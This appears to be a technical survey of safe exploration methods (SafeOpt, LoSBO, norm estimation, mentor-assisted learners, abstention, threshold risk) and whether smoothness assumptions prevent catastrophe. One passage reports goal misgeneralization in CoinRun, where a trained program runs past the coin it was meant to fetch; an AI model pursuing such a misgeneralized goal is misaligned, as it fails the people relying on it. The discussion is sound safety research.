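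The methods differ most in what the designer has to know beforehand.

| Method | What replaces smoothness | What it guarantees | Price | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shielding | A model of everything each action can do | No disaster while the model holds | Building and solving the model | Outcomes missing from the model |
| Monotonicity alone | More is never safer | Everything below a safe level is safe | No safe step upwards | Dangers at both extremes |
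| Bayesian pessimism | The true world is among the models | A low chance of causing a new kind of disaster | Far too much computation, and possibly constant deferral | A real world that is not on the list |
| Learning elsewhere | Failures there have the same causes | None by itself | Simulators, broken specimens, or harm to others | Missing mechanisms and effects of size |
| Independent barriers | Layers rarely fail together | A low chance of total failure | Extra equipment and inspection | Shared causes |
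| Physical impossibility | A law of nature that applies to the design | No action can cause that disaster | Lost capabilities | Other routes to disaster |

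## Can a learner know how fast harm can change?

A certified step is guaranteed to be safe only if the Lipschitz constant L is not too small. A learner that has tried only safe actions can't reliably measure L, because it knows only how fast safety changes among those actions. The learner that moved along a line towards a safety threshold of zero measured safety as 0.6 at x = 0 and 0.4 at x = 0.6, a slope of one third. If it had used that slope as L, it would have certified everything up to x = 1.8 from the second measurement, although safety then fell faster and reached zero at about 1.13. If it had doubled the estimate, it would still have certified actions up to 1.2.

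L is the steepest slope between any two points, so each pair of measurements gives only a lower limit on it. More trials can raise the estimate of L without showing that it is high enough. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states that nobody can estimate an upper bound on L without sampling every point.

A learner that must stay safe also faces a circular problem, because it needs trials to estimate L but can't tell which trials are safe without knowing L. The learner on the line had to assume an L before taking its second measurement. Fiedler and colleagues therefore reject statistical estimates of L wherever a single unsafe trial is unacceptable.

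### Unsafe trials with a fixed margin

SafeOpt also needs B, the limit on how irregular the safety function is, to set the width of the range around its model's prediction. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reports that most practical applications still use a fixed width instead, such as 2 or 3 standard deviations either side.

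To see how often such ranges fail, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions, all equally irregular by the model's own measure. For each function, they simulated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each data set. On average, part of the function lay more than two standard deviations from the prediction in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets.

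The standard deviation of that count was 3,882, which is not far below the largest possible for counts between 0 and 10,000 with this average. So the ranges must have held nearly always for many of the functions and failed nearly always for others. A designer who has only one function and doesn't know its shape can't tell which kind it is.

A range can fail somewhere without causing an unsafe trial, so Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt itself, with the range fixed at two standard deviations. On the worst of 100 functions, 2,862 of 10,000 runs included an unsafe trial, and the average across all the functions was about 4%. SafeOpt had a valid L in all these runs, so the unsafe trials happened because the range was too narrow.

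### What the RKHS norm measures

The number B is an upper limit on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. The kernel described earlier, k = exp(−d²/2s²), has the shape of a smooth hill. An RKHS contains the functions that one can build by adding up such hills, with positive or negative heights, including the limits of some endless sums. If f consists of hills with heights αᵢ centred at points xᵢ, its norm ‖f‖ is given by

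‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The norm measures a function's total complexity over its whole domain. A single hill of height 1 has a norm of 1. A hundred such hills, too far apart to overlap, have a norm of 10, because their squared norms add up to 100. With a length scale s of 1, the Lipschitz constant is about 0.61 in both cases, since it depends only on the steepest point.

An engineer may know how fast a temperature can rise and can derive the Lipschitz constant L from that. To bound the norm, the engineer would need to know how many hills and dips the function has, how large they are and how they overlap. The norm also depends on the kernel. A hill half as wide as the kernel's has twice the Lipschitz constant, but its norm is infinite, so no value of B is valid. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the norm and found no realistic case in which anyone had used them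 to derive an upper bound from ordinary engineering knowledge.

Guessing the norm is risky in both directions. On the function where the fixed range did worst, SafeOpt made no unsafe trials in 10,000 runs when it used a proven formula for the range and the true norm of 10. It made at least one unsafe trial in 1,338 runs when Fiedler and colleagues set the norm to 2.5. A guess that is too high widens the range until the learner can't certify anything new as safe, and designers have little basis for judging what counts as high.

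### Relying on L alone

Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm that does without the norm, called Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO). After a measurement y at x′, it certifies an action x if

y − E − L · d(x′, x) ≥ h,

where E is the largest possible measurement error and h is the safety threshold. The Gaussian process still helps to choose which certified action to try next, but it has no role in certifying them. A badly chosen kernel can waste trials but can't make one unsafe.

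The proof is the same as for the original certification rule. If L and E are valid and the starting actions are safe, every trial is safe, and no probability of failure accumulates across trials.

Fiedler and colleagues note that the same argument works if we replace the straight-line limit with any known curve that rises continuously from zero with distance. In the braking example, the speed of impact has no Lipschitz constant, but it changes by at most 4√d metres per second when the shortfall changes by d metres, so a learner could use that curve.

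They compared the methods on 100 functions with a true norm of 10, running each method 10,000 times per function. The last column shows how far the learner's chosen setting got on the way from the safety threshold to the best possible value.

| Method | Runs with an unsafe trial | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, range fixed at 2 standard deviations | 3.95% | 1.9% | 88.8% |
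| SafeOpt, norm set to 2.5 | 0.86% | 3.2% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm set to 10 | 0% | 30.4% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm set to 20 | 0% | 68.3% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0.02% | 90.9% |

LoSBO was as safe as SafeOpt with the true norm, and it found better settings. But these tests don't show that anyone can know L, because the experimenters calculated it by evaluating each function on a fine grid, including the unsafe parts, and adding 10%. With a valid L, the proof already rules out unsafe trials. LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of exploring everything it can safely reach, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect it could get stuck in unusual cases, though they never saw this happen.

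A learner that plans many steps ahead also needs much more data if it relies on L alone. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still assumes a known limit on the norm, and notes that with Lipschitz continuity alone, the amount of data needed would grow exponentially with the number of steps. If each step can multiply an error by 1.1, fifty steps can multiply it by about 117. If the designer cautiously assumes 1.2, the figure is about 9,100.

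Menn and colleagues used expert knowledge and simulations to choose L for their self-driving car. The car's performance improved by about 70% over 15 safe laps when one setting was adjustable, and by about 28% over 13 safe laps when three were.

One of the safety limits restricted how sharply the car turned after a simulated sideways disturbance. For this limit, Menn and colleagues used an L of 3 in the simulations and 1.5 on the car. Halving L doubles every certified distance. The safe laps don't show that 1.5 was valid, because a learner can use too low an L and still happen to avoid the steep places. In the simulations, a version of SafeOpt without a valid norm limit made no unsafe trials either.

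### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, object that L and the largest measurement error are usually unknown too, and that estimating L is itself delicate. They keep the norm and estimate it from the learner's measurements. A program generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far, then adds a statistical margin to their average norm. In an example with a true norm of 1, the estimate had to be at least 5.71 after five measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

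Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, improved the method. They rank 1,000 random functions by norm, discard nearly 80 of the largest, and use the largest remaining norm as their estimate. Under their assumptions, they can be 99% confident that the estimate has at least a 90% chance of being high enough. In a test on 200 functions with known norms, it was too low for two. The resulting algorithm tuned a real pendulum's controller over 30 rounds without an unsafe trial.

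The guarantee assumes that the norm of the real safety function, which nobody has seen, behaves like another random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. The heights of 1,000 randomly chosen residents of a town are good evidence about the height of the next resident chosen at random. But the program makes up its functions rather than sampling them from real safety functions. It builds each one from hundreds of randomly placed hills, with heights between −1 and 1, and adjusts some of the hills to fit the data. The 200 test functions were also random sums of hills, so they resembled the generated ones much more closely than a real safety function might.

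Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption implies access to nature's own probability distribution, which nobody has in practice. They reply that SafeOpt's fixed limit B also restricts which functions are possible, and that their estimate at least responds to data. That makes it better than a blind guess, but the assumption is most likely to fail for a function with an unusual steep drop, which is where a learner most needs it to hold. Even if it holds, the guaranteed probability of staying safe in their experiments is only about 89%.

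Safe data can also mislead, because a system may behave most smoothly deep inside its safe region. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system that multiplies its distance from a target by *a* at every step. If *a* is 0.9999, a distance of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 after 100,000 steps. If *a* is 1.0001, it grows to about 22,000.

They use this example to argue for estimating the norm separately in small areas around each measurement, so that steepness far away doesn't make the learner too cautious. This speeds up exploration. But a learner at *a* = 0.9999 needs to know how steep the function is just ahead, and measurements at lower values of *a* give little information about that.

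Later work has continued to estimate the norm from samples. In one example, *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) fits a function to 50 data points and checks the resulting error bound on a fine grid. A learner that must avoid unsafe trials can't make that check on the real system.

Tokmak and colleagues suggest that L is as hard to know as the norm, but this depends on where the knowledge comes from. Measurements alone can't give an upper limit on either. A limit on the norm implies a limit on L, which is B/s for the kernel above, and Tokmak and colleagues use a link of this kind to replace L in their work on measurement noise. A limit on L doesn't imply a limit on the norm, so limiting L requires less knowledge. L also has a physical meaning that an engineer can check. Stenger and colleagues, who include two of LoSBO's designers, accept that finding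 an upper bound on L is "not trivial" and suggest simulation or a sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the result responds to changes in each setting.

### Where a credible limit can come from

A credible limit on L has to cover actions the learner hasn't tried, so it must come from something other than the learner's own trials, such as geometry. A rover's distance from the edge of a crater never changes by more than one metre per metre driven, whatever the crater's shape, so L is exactly 1. Physical laws are nearly as good. Conservation of energy gives a limit for the heated water tank, but that limit fails if a chemical reaction in the tank also releases heat.

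In a simulation, the designer can safely measure slopes on both sides of the boundary. But the resulting L will be too low if the simulator leaves out whatever makes harm change steeply in the real system. For example, a simulator of the steel rod that left out sideways bending would give too low an L.

Tests of similar products can also help. Suppose a manufacturer has tested 300 pumps of the same model over their full range, some of them to destruction, and recorded the steepest slope for each. By the 3/n rule, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of further pumps will have a steeper slope than any recorded so far. Like Tokmak and colleagues' estimate, this assumes that the next case comes from the same population, but here the shared production line gives a physical reason to believe it, at least until the manufacturer changes a supplier or the pumps wear out. A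 system that is the only one of its kind has no similar units to test.

### A spike that nobody has sampled

*Functions with average smoothness* (2020) points out that a single pair of points can make L arbitrarily large even if the function is nearly constant everywhere else. It proposes using the average steepness instead. The average suits a program whose occasional errors do little harm, but a learner avoiding catastrophe has to account for the rare steep places.

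Random sampling gives only partial protection. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) estimates L from noisy samples and calculates how many it needs. After

N = (1/ε) ln(1/δ)

random samples, a limit that fits all of them will, with probability at least 1 − δ, fail for less than a share ε of further cases drawn in the same way. With δ at 1%, this takes about 4,600 samples for a share of one in a thousand and 4.6 million for one in a million. A narrow spike may lie entirely within the remaining share.

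According to *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019), a function's steepest slope, L, is hardest to estimate when it occurs at a single point, because two samples must land close to that point, on opposite sides of it. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) shows that estimating L also becomes harder as the number of dimensions grows.

Suppose safety collapses only when every setting of a machine lies within a particular tenth of its range. A random trial finds the collapse one time in ten if the machine has one setting, but only one time in a million if it has six. With six settings, a learner needs about three million random trials for a 95% chance of finding the collapse. If safety is nearly constant elsewhere, the estimate of L stays close to zero until a trial causes the catastrophe.

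The learner also cannot assume an L large enough to allow for any such spike, because the steps it could certify as safe would then shrink to almost nothing.

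## Is smoothness enough to avoid catastrophe?

In a world with no spikes, even a learner that knows L exactly can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues proved this in 2024 for a learner that acts many times and may ask a mentor for help. In their proof, each mistake adds only a small risk, but the learner makes thousands of mistakes. It can avoid catastrophe only if the right behaviour is simple enough to learn from a limited number of the mentor's answers.

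### Risks that multiply

At each step, the learner sees a situation x and either acts alone or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff μ(x, y) is the chance that action y avoids catastrophe in situation x, and the payoffs multiply over the run. The learner never observes the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

The learner's regret is the mentor's chance of surviving the same situations minus the learner's chance. If the mentor would have a 99% chance of surviving and the learner a 95% chance, the regret is 0.04. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret for the whole run and the share of steps on which the learner asks the mentor to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows. Most learning theory requires only that the average loss per step approach zero, which is too weak here because small risks compound.

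### Local generalization

To act alone, the learner has to reuse answers that the mentor gave in similar situations. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume what they call local generalization. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

for all situations x and x′. Both payoffs are for the present situation x. The first is for what the mentor would do here, and the second is for what the mentor would do in the similar situation x′. The assumption limits how much safety the learner can lose by copying the mentor's answer from nearby.

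Lipschitz continuity, by contrast, compares the same action in two situations. It implies local generalization if the mentor always picks the safest action. Suppose the learner is at x and copies the mentor's action from x′, a distance d away. At x′, that action is at least as safe as the one the mentor would choose at x. Each action's payoff changes by at most L · d between the two situations, so at x the copied action is at most 2L · d worse than the mentor's choice. With L = 1 and d = 0.01, the learner loses at most two percentage points.

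Local generalization does not imply that danger changes smoothly, although the main text of the 2024 paper states the relation in that direction. A mentor who takes the same action everywhere satisfies local generalization with L = 0, however abruptly the danger changes. If fog suddenly makes every action riskier, the mentor's earlier action may still be the best one. Local generalization fails when the right action changes abruptly and the old one becomes deadly, as when a forager's mentor eats one mushroom and rejects another of almost the same colour.

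### A smooth world that defeats the learner

The impossibility proof uses a world with no abrupt changes. Situations arrive at random as points on a line from 0 to 1, which is divided into 100 equal sections. A coin toss for each section has fixed in advance which of two actions is right there. The right action is perfectly safe. The wrong one is also safe at the edges of a section, but its payoff falls at a rate of L towards the middle. With L = 1, it falls from 1 to 0.995. Because both actions are safe at every edge, the right action can switch from one section to the next without a jump in either payoff.

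An answer in one section gives no information about any other, so a learner that never asks the mentor can only guess. Each wrong guess has, on average, a 0.0025 probability of causing catastrophe. Over 10,000 steps, the learner guesses wrong about 5,000 times, so its chance of survival is about e^(−12.5), or 4 in a million, while the mentor always survives.

This learner could have survived by asking once in each section, but it would fail again in a world with more sections. If it asks 100 times and there are 200 sections, it must guess in at least half of them, and its chance of survival is about 4%. If it asks 1,000 times in a million steps and there are 2,000 sections, the chance is about 3 in 100 trillion.

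There can't be too many sections, because the payoff has less room to fall in a narrow section. With 10,000 sections and 10,000 steps, a wrong guess lowers the payoff by only 0.000025 on average, and even a learner that is always wrong survives with a probability of about 78%. The proof therefore needs more sections than questions but far fewer sections than steps. This is possible whenever the share of steps on which the learner asks a question approaches zero as the run gets longer. For any such learner, the worst-case regret approaches 1, even if the learner knows L and the full list of situations in advance.

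Watching for accidents would hardly help. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 1,200 trials without an accident to rule out a risk of 0.0025, and each of the 100 sections comes up only about 100 times. A learner that could measure safety precisely, as SafeOpt assumes, would quickly notice the difference between the two actions, but the theorem is about harms whose probability the learner can't measure.

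### Making mistakes both rare and cheap

In the section world, the mentor needs a separate rule for every section, and the number of sections grows without limit as runs get longer. The positive result of Plaut and colleagues excludes such mentors because it requires the mentor's policy (a rule that assigns an action to every situation) to belong to a class of limited complexity that the learner is given.

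One measure of the complexity of a class of policies is its VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of two actions. The policies that brake whenever an obstacle is closer than some cutoff have a VC dimension of 1, because no such policy brakes for the farther of two obstacles but not for the nearer one. The policies in a world of 100 sections have a VC dimension of 100.

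A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations don't cluster too heavily in any small region. If an opponent can choose every situation, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that is infinite even for the braking cutoffs.

The learner chooses among policies with an established algorithm, Hedge. It gives each policy a weight, picks a policy at random in proportion to the weights, and reduces the weight of every policy that disagrees with an answer from the mentor. Suppose four policies brake when an obstacle is 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres away, and each disagreement halves a policy's weight. If the mentor brakes for an obstacle at 25 metres, the first two policies lose half their weight, and the chance that the learner follows one of them falls from a half to a third. After five such answers, the chance is 3%. The learner asks some questions at random times to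 keep the weights up to date. If there are infinitely many policies, it uses a finite set that approximates them closely.

Hedge makes mistakes rare, but a single mistake could still be fatal. Before acting, the learner looks for a precedent, a recorded situation in which the mentor chose the action that Hedge now proposes. If the nearest precedent is farther from the current situation than a set radius, the learner asks the mentor. For example, Hedge may propose not braking for an obstacle 25 metres away when the nearest obstacle for which the mentor didn't brake was 31 metres away. The difference is six metres, so with a radius of one metre, the learner asks.

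By local generalization, an action with a precedent within radius r costs at most L · r in safety. The regret for the whole run is then at most

(number of mistakes) × L × r.

With 50 mistakes, L = 1 and a radius of 0.0001, the regret is at most 0.005. The method has to limit both the number of mistakes and the loss from each one. In the section world, precedents keep the loss from each mistake small, but the learner never stops making mistakes.

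The learner doesn't need to know L, which removes the main difficulty with SafeOpt. It behaves the same way whatever L is, but its guarantee weakens as L grows, so anyone who wants to know how safe the learner will be still needs a value for L.

The total risk can shrink as runs get longer because the designer sets a smaller radius for longer planned runs. With one-dimensional situations, the radius is 0.01 for a thousand steps and 0.0001 for a million. A learner with a longer planned run therefore requires closer precedents and asks more questions in total.

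The result also assumes that the policy class contains the mentor's policy. Nobody can write down a class that is simple enough to learn and certain to include a surgeon's judgement. If the class leaves out the mentor's policy, the precedent rule still limits how much each action adds to the risk of catastrophe, but a million actions that each add 0.0001 leave almost no chance of survival.

### The price of dimension

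The dimension n is the number of quantities that describe a situation, and T is the number of steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret in the 2024 paper shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the share of steps on which the learner asks a question shrinks as T^(−1/(4n+2)). In a 2025 extension by Plaut and colleagues, both shrink as T^(−1/(2n+2)). These rates give the following figures at a million steps.

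| Dimensions | Regret, 2024 | Steps with a question, 2024 | Regret, 2025 | Steps with a question, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% | 0.03 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.28 | 53% | 0.32 | 32% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% | 0.53 | 53% |

In ten dimensions, the learner asks for help on most steps and may still have only about half the mentor's chance of survival. At the 2024 rate, reducing the regret to 0.01 would take 10⁴² steps. These figures show how the guarantees scale, not how a particular learner would perform. The logarithm alone would multiply the 2024 regrets by about 14, raising those for five and ten dimensions above 1, where they guarantee nothing.

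The 2024 paper also gives a bound with no hidden constants for one-dimensional problems where the mentor's action changes only a few times along the line. The learner divides the line into intervals, asks the mentor once in each, and splits an interval in two after using it often enough. If the mentor's action changes once, L = 1 and the line is one unit long, the learner can complete a million steps with at most 100,000 questions and a regret of at most 0.01. This holds even if an opponent chooses the situations.

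The number of precedents a learner needs grows exponentially with dimension, because they must cover every direction. About ten precedents, 0.1 apart, cover a line one unit long, but a ten-dimensional cube with sides of the same length needs about ten billion. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting the learner with a record of past cases, which would supply many precedents without the learner having to ask questions. If real situations vary in only a few important ways, the effective dimension may also be much lower than the number of measurements, but someone has to find out which ways those are.

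### Simple behaviour without smoothness

A simple mentor policy isn't enough to avoid catastrophe without smoothness either. Plaut and colleagues prove this with a mentor who takes one action inside a single interval of the line and another action everywhere else. The class of such policies has a VC dimension of only 2, and the situations arrive evenly spread. But the proof drops the assumption of local generalization, and any departure from the mentor's choice is immediately fatal.

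Suppose the special interval is one of 1,000 equal sections and the learner asks 100 questions in 10,000 steps. The special section will come up about ten times, and there is at least a 90% chance that the learner never asks in it. If the learner always takes the usual action, it dies the first time the special section comes up. If it tries the other action in a section where it hasn't asked, that section is almost certainly not the special one, and the learner dies. As runs get longer, regret again approaches 1 for any learner that asks on a share of steps approaching zero.

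A learner that rarely asks its mentor for help needs limits on both the complexity of the mentor's policy and the harm a mistake can do. Smoothness is one way to get the second limit. Plaut and colleagues mention Bayesian inference as a possible substitute, and Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent uses it to avoid unprecedented actions without measuring the distance between situations.

### When actions change what comes next

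The 2024 theory compares the learner with the mentor in the same situations. This comparison is too lenient when actions have lasting effects. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, for example, a learner that has gone to Hell incurs no further regret, because the mentor would do no better from there.

Plaut and colleagues (2025) therefore start the learner and the mentor in the same state and let each continue alone. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the learner reaches Hell, the learner loses one unit of reward on every later step, for a total regret of T − 1. The learner now has to earn reward as well as survive, and the aim is for its average regret per step to approach zero.

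In this setting, local generalization applies to where an action leads. If the learner copies the mentor's answer from a state at distance d, the probability of any set of next states can change by at most L · d. The proof treats any departure from the mentor's likely path as a catastrophe. If the learner's total chance of departing is at most R, it spends nearly all its time in states the mentor would have visited, and it loses at most about R per step and at most (T + 1) · R in total.

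The algorithm needs no changes for this. A robot that never moves can avoid many accidents while achieving nothing, but the guarantee must hold in every world that fits the assumptions, including those where standing still is fatal. The learner therefore has to do roughly what the mentor does.

Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed finitely many states, so the learner could eventually ask about every one. The new result covers infinitely many states, but its regret also grows with dimension. At a million steps, again leaving out constants and logarithms, the average regret per step is 0.03 in one dimension and 0.53 in ten. A learner that went to Hell on its first step with a probability of 3% would also have an average regret of 0.03, so even the one-dimensional figure allows a considerable risk of permanent loss.

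### Abstaining when there is no mentor

Liaw and Plaut replace the mentor with the option to abstain for a reward of zero. Acting means following an existing policy that works in familiar situations, which are represented by a single point. The policy's reward is at most 1 and, as before, falls by no more than L per unit of distance. The learner observes the reward, with some noise, only when it acts.

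The first impossibility result shows that the learner must check the distance before acting. Suppose the first situation is 2 units away with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 units with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected distance, so if the reward is 1 minus the distance, the expected loss from acting is infinite. A learner that always acts on the first step, as many standard algorithms do, therefore has infinite expected regret. If the distances had an upper limit, the expected loss would be finite but could still be enormous.

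The second result shows that a cautious learner may get no information to learn from. It uses the same two worlds as Liaw and Plaut's earlier example, where the reward for acting either stays at 1 or falls steadily with distance. With L = 1, 1,000 steps and every situation 1,000 units away, a single trial could lose 999 units of reward, while never trying could mean missing 1,000. Either way, the possible loss grows in proportion to the length of the run, and no algorithm can guarantee better.

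Between these extremes, the learner can explore within a trusted region around the familiar point. Liaw and Plaut set the region's radius at the natural logarithm of T, which is about 14 for a million steps, and divide the region into small cells. The learner acts in each cell until the evidence shows that acting there is harmful, and it always abstains outside the region. If the situations come independently from a fixed distribution, the average regret per step approaches zero.

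This learner does try harmful actions. With L = 1 and a radius of 14, a single trial could lose about 14 units. The algorithm allows this because a million steps can make up for it. That may be reasonable for a company that can absorb small financial losses, but not for a patient who could die in one trial. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable on every timescale, since a long enough run can outweigh any loss. The method therefore limits the size of each harm but doesn't rule out catastrophe in the sense used here.

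The guarantee is also slow to take effect. In one dimension, ignoring constants, the main term in the bound on average regret is T^(−1/3) · (ln T)². This is about 1.9 at a million steps and drops below 1 only after about 25 million, while a learner that always abstained would lose at most 1 per step. The learner also needs to know L, which the learner with a mentor does not.

### How safe is the mentor?

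Low regret means the learner is nearly as safe as its mentor. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster per step, its chance of avoiding disaster for a million steps is 37%, and a learner with no regret does no better. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

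That rule is sensible but hard to check. The learner asks the mentor for help most often in unfamiliar situations, where the mentor may also have little experience. A driving instructor with 30 years of accident-free driving may never have driven on black ice. The theory also assumes that the mentor's policy never changes, but a human supervisor gets tired and learns.

In the research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that asking for help lets one person supervise many systems, because nobody has to watch each of them constantly. The number of systems depends on how often they ask. If an answer takes as long as a step, one mentor can serve at most ten learners that each ask on 10% of steps, but only one that asks on 72%. People may also answer too slowly, so Plaut suggests that the learner do nothing, or follow a safe fallback policy, until help arrives, though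 a car on a motorway doesn't always have a safe fallback.

### Can the learner recognise an unfamiliar situation?

The precedent rule depends on a measure of distance that reflects danger. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray are close in size but not in danger if the risk of cancer jumps at 3 millimetres, like the two meals that differ by one ingredient. Plaut and colleagues reply that the learner needs only the distance to the nearest precedent, not a full description in which danger changes slowly. This makes the task easier, but the theorem still requires the distance to be exactly right. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that this is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

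Plaut and co-authors tested such detectors in CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had shown that when the coin is always at the far end during training, a program may learn to run to the end instead of fetching the coin. If the coin is later moved, the program still avoids the enemies skilfully but runs past the coin. Putting the coin in random places during training makes this less likely, but the designers have to know beforehand that the coin's position matters.

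In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let the program ask a supervisor for help. Help consistently improved its performance. But under methods that used its internal state to decide when to ask, the program asked only after making a mistake. Further tests suggested that the internal state didn't represent the coin at all.

This is a serious problem for the precedent rule. If the internal state contains no information about the coin, two levels that differ only in the coin's position are at distance zero. The program always finds a precedent and never asks for help, even though the two levels require different actions. No value of L can make local generalization hold for this distance, because the loss from a mistake would have to be zero too. A distance computed from the picture on the screen would separate the two levels, but it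 would also separate levels that differ only in scenery.

Plaut's research agenda describes a later version of the experiment, in which the supervisor took over for the rest of the level whenever the program asked for help. Several established detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. The two best methods were simple: asking when the program's preferred action had a low probability, and asking with a fixed probability at every step. The second worked because a program that has missed the coin keeps playing, so it has more chances to ask. As Plaut notes, this helps only because reaching the wall without the coin does no harm. If the wall were deadly, the request would often come too late.

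Language models give somewhat better signs of their own uncertainty. Plaut and co-authors gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models and compared the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer with how often it was right. In models trained for chat, answers with higher probabilities were more often right, and this link was stronger in more capable models. But a probability of 90% didn't mean that the answer was right 90% of the time. A designer could use these probabilities to decide when a model should ask for help, but would need tests with known answers to choose the cutoff. Those tests may not resemble the situation that leads to a catastrophe.

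Abstaining has also helped somewhat in practice. In another experiment from the agenda, 12 language models did 144 simulated tasks with tools such as web browsers. Telling the models to quit whenever they couldn't rule out negative consequences raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Plaut points out that any reminder about safety might have had the same effect, and that the experiment used only one set of tasks. An average score is also a poor measure of the rarest and worst failures.

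## Do small steps help when a threshold gives no signal?

SafeOpt's small steps are useful because the learner measures its remaining margin after each one. Someone blowing up a balloon can't do this, because an intact balloon gives no sign of how many more breaths it can take. Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds*, uses this example to explain what he calls "affirmative" learning. Survival shows that the present level is safe, and that all lower levels are safe too if raising the level never reduces the risk, but it doesn't show how near the threshold is. His main case is a freshwater reservoir near the sea, whose users don't know how far they can draw the water down before salt water enters and ruins the reservoir permanently.

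Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, and the learner knows that 50 is safe. The threshold must then lie between 50 and 100, so a single move to 60 is safe with probability 40/50, or 0.8. If the learner stops at 55 on the way, the first step is safe with probability 45/50, or 0.9. If that step succeeds, the threshold must lie between 55 and 100, so the second step is safe with probability 40/45, or about 0.889. The chance of completing both steps is 0.9 × 40/45, or 0.8, the same as for the single move.

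The same is true for any number of steps and any distribution. If L(x) is the probability that the threshold lies above x, a move from s to x succeeds with probability L(x)/L(s), because the terms for the intermediate stops cancel out. A learner allowed a total risk of 1% can go from 50 to at most 50.5, however it divides the distance.

A run of successes can even mislead. If the learner moves one unit at a time from 50, the first step has a 2% risk. By 90 it has taken 40 safe steps, and the next step has a 10% risk. The 3/n rule would put that risk at no more than 7.5%, but the rule applies to repeated trials of the same risk, and here each step tests a new level.

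### Once or never

Whether an experiment is worthwhile depends on what the learner could gain. Suppose a learner at level x earns x per period, but earns nothing ever again once it crosses the threshold. If it knows 30 is safe, it could move to 50 with a 71% chance of success. Its average earnings would be 35.7 per period, compared with 30 for staying. If it spent one period at 40 first, it would earn an average of 34.3 in that period and 35.7 in each later one. The extra step lowers average earnings by 1.4 in the first period and leaves the total risk of crossing the threshold unchanged.

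*Learning with Abandonment* (Johari and Schmit, 2018) gives a general argument that small steps don't help. Consider a company deciding how many emails to send a subscriber, who will leave forever if the number exceeds a personal threshold. Suppose the best plan were to send 40 now and 50 next. If the threshold is below 40, the subscriber leaves immediately whether the company sends 40 or 50. If the threshold is above 40, then 50 is the best choice for a company that knows this, which is why the plan moves there next. So sending 50 from the start would have been at least as good.

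Waiting doesn't help either. A learner that prefers to stay where it is today will have the same knowledge and options tomorrow, so it will stay again. Any experiment therefore happens immediately or never. Diekert proves this for a broad class of payoffs, including cases where users still get the extra water in the period when they cross the threshold.

A more valuable status quo justifies less risk. In the example, a move from s to x is worthwhile only if its chance of success is greater than s/x. To justify moving to 60, a learner at 20 needs a chance above one third, while a learner at 50 needs one above five sixths (about 0.83). The chance from 50 is 0.8, so that learner should stay there. In Diekert's own example, extra consumption has a diminishing benefit. With a threshold between 0 and 100 and a discount of 5% per period, his formula gives these results.

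| Level known to be safe | Best step | Risk of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.1 | 35% |
| 10 | 24.9 | 28% |
| 20 | 14.7 | 18% |
| 30 | 4.6 | 7% |
| 50 | 0 | 0% |

These risks are large because the calculation counts disaster only as a loss of future benefits. In the simpler example, if disaster also did harm equal to losing 60 per period, no step from 20 would be worthwhile. A learner that must never cause a catastrophe can't take any of these steps.

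Sharing the resource usually makes matters worse because each user keeps the gain from drawing more water, while all of them bear the risk. With ten users and no level yet known to be safe, Diekert's formula gives a combined first step of 50.9 instead of 35.1, even if the users coordinate on the more cautious of two possible outcomes. In the other, they all rush to empty the reservoir.

### When small steps regain their value

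Small steps help if the harm depends on how far the learner overshoots. A learner that moves from 50 to 60 in a single step and crosses the threshold overshoots it by 5 units on average, compared with half a unit if it moves one unit at a time. The chance of crossing is 20% either way, so small steps reduce the size of the harm but not its likelihood.

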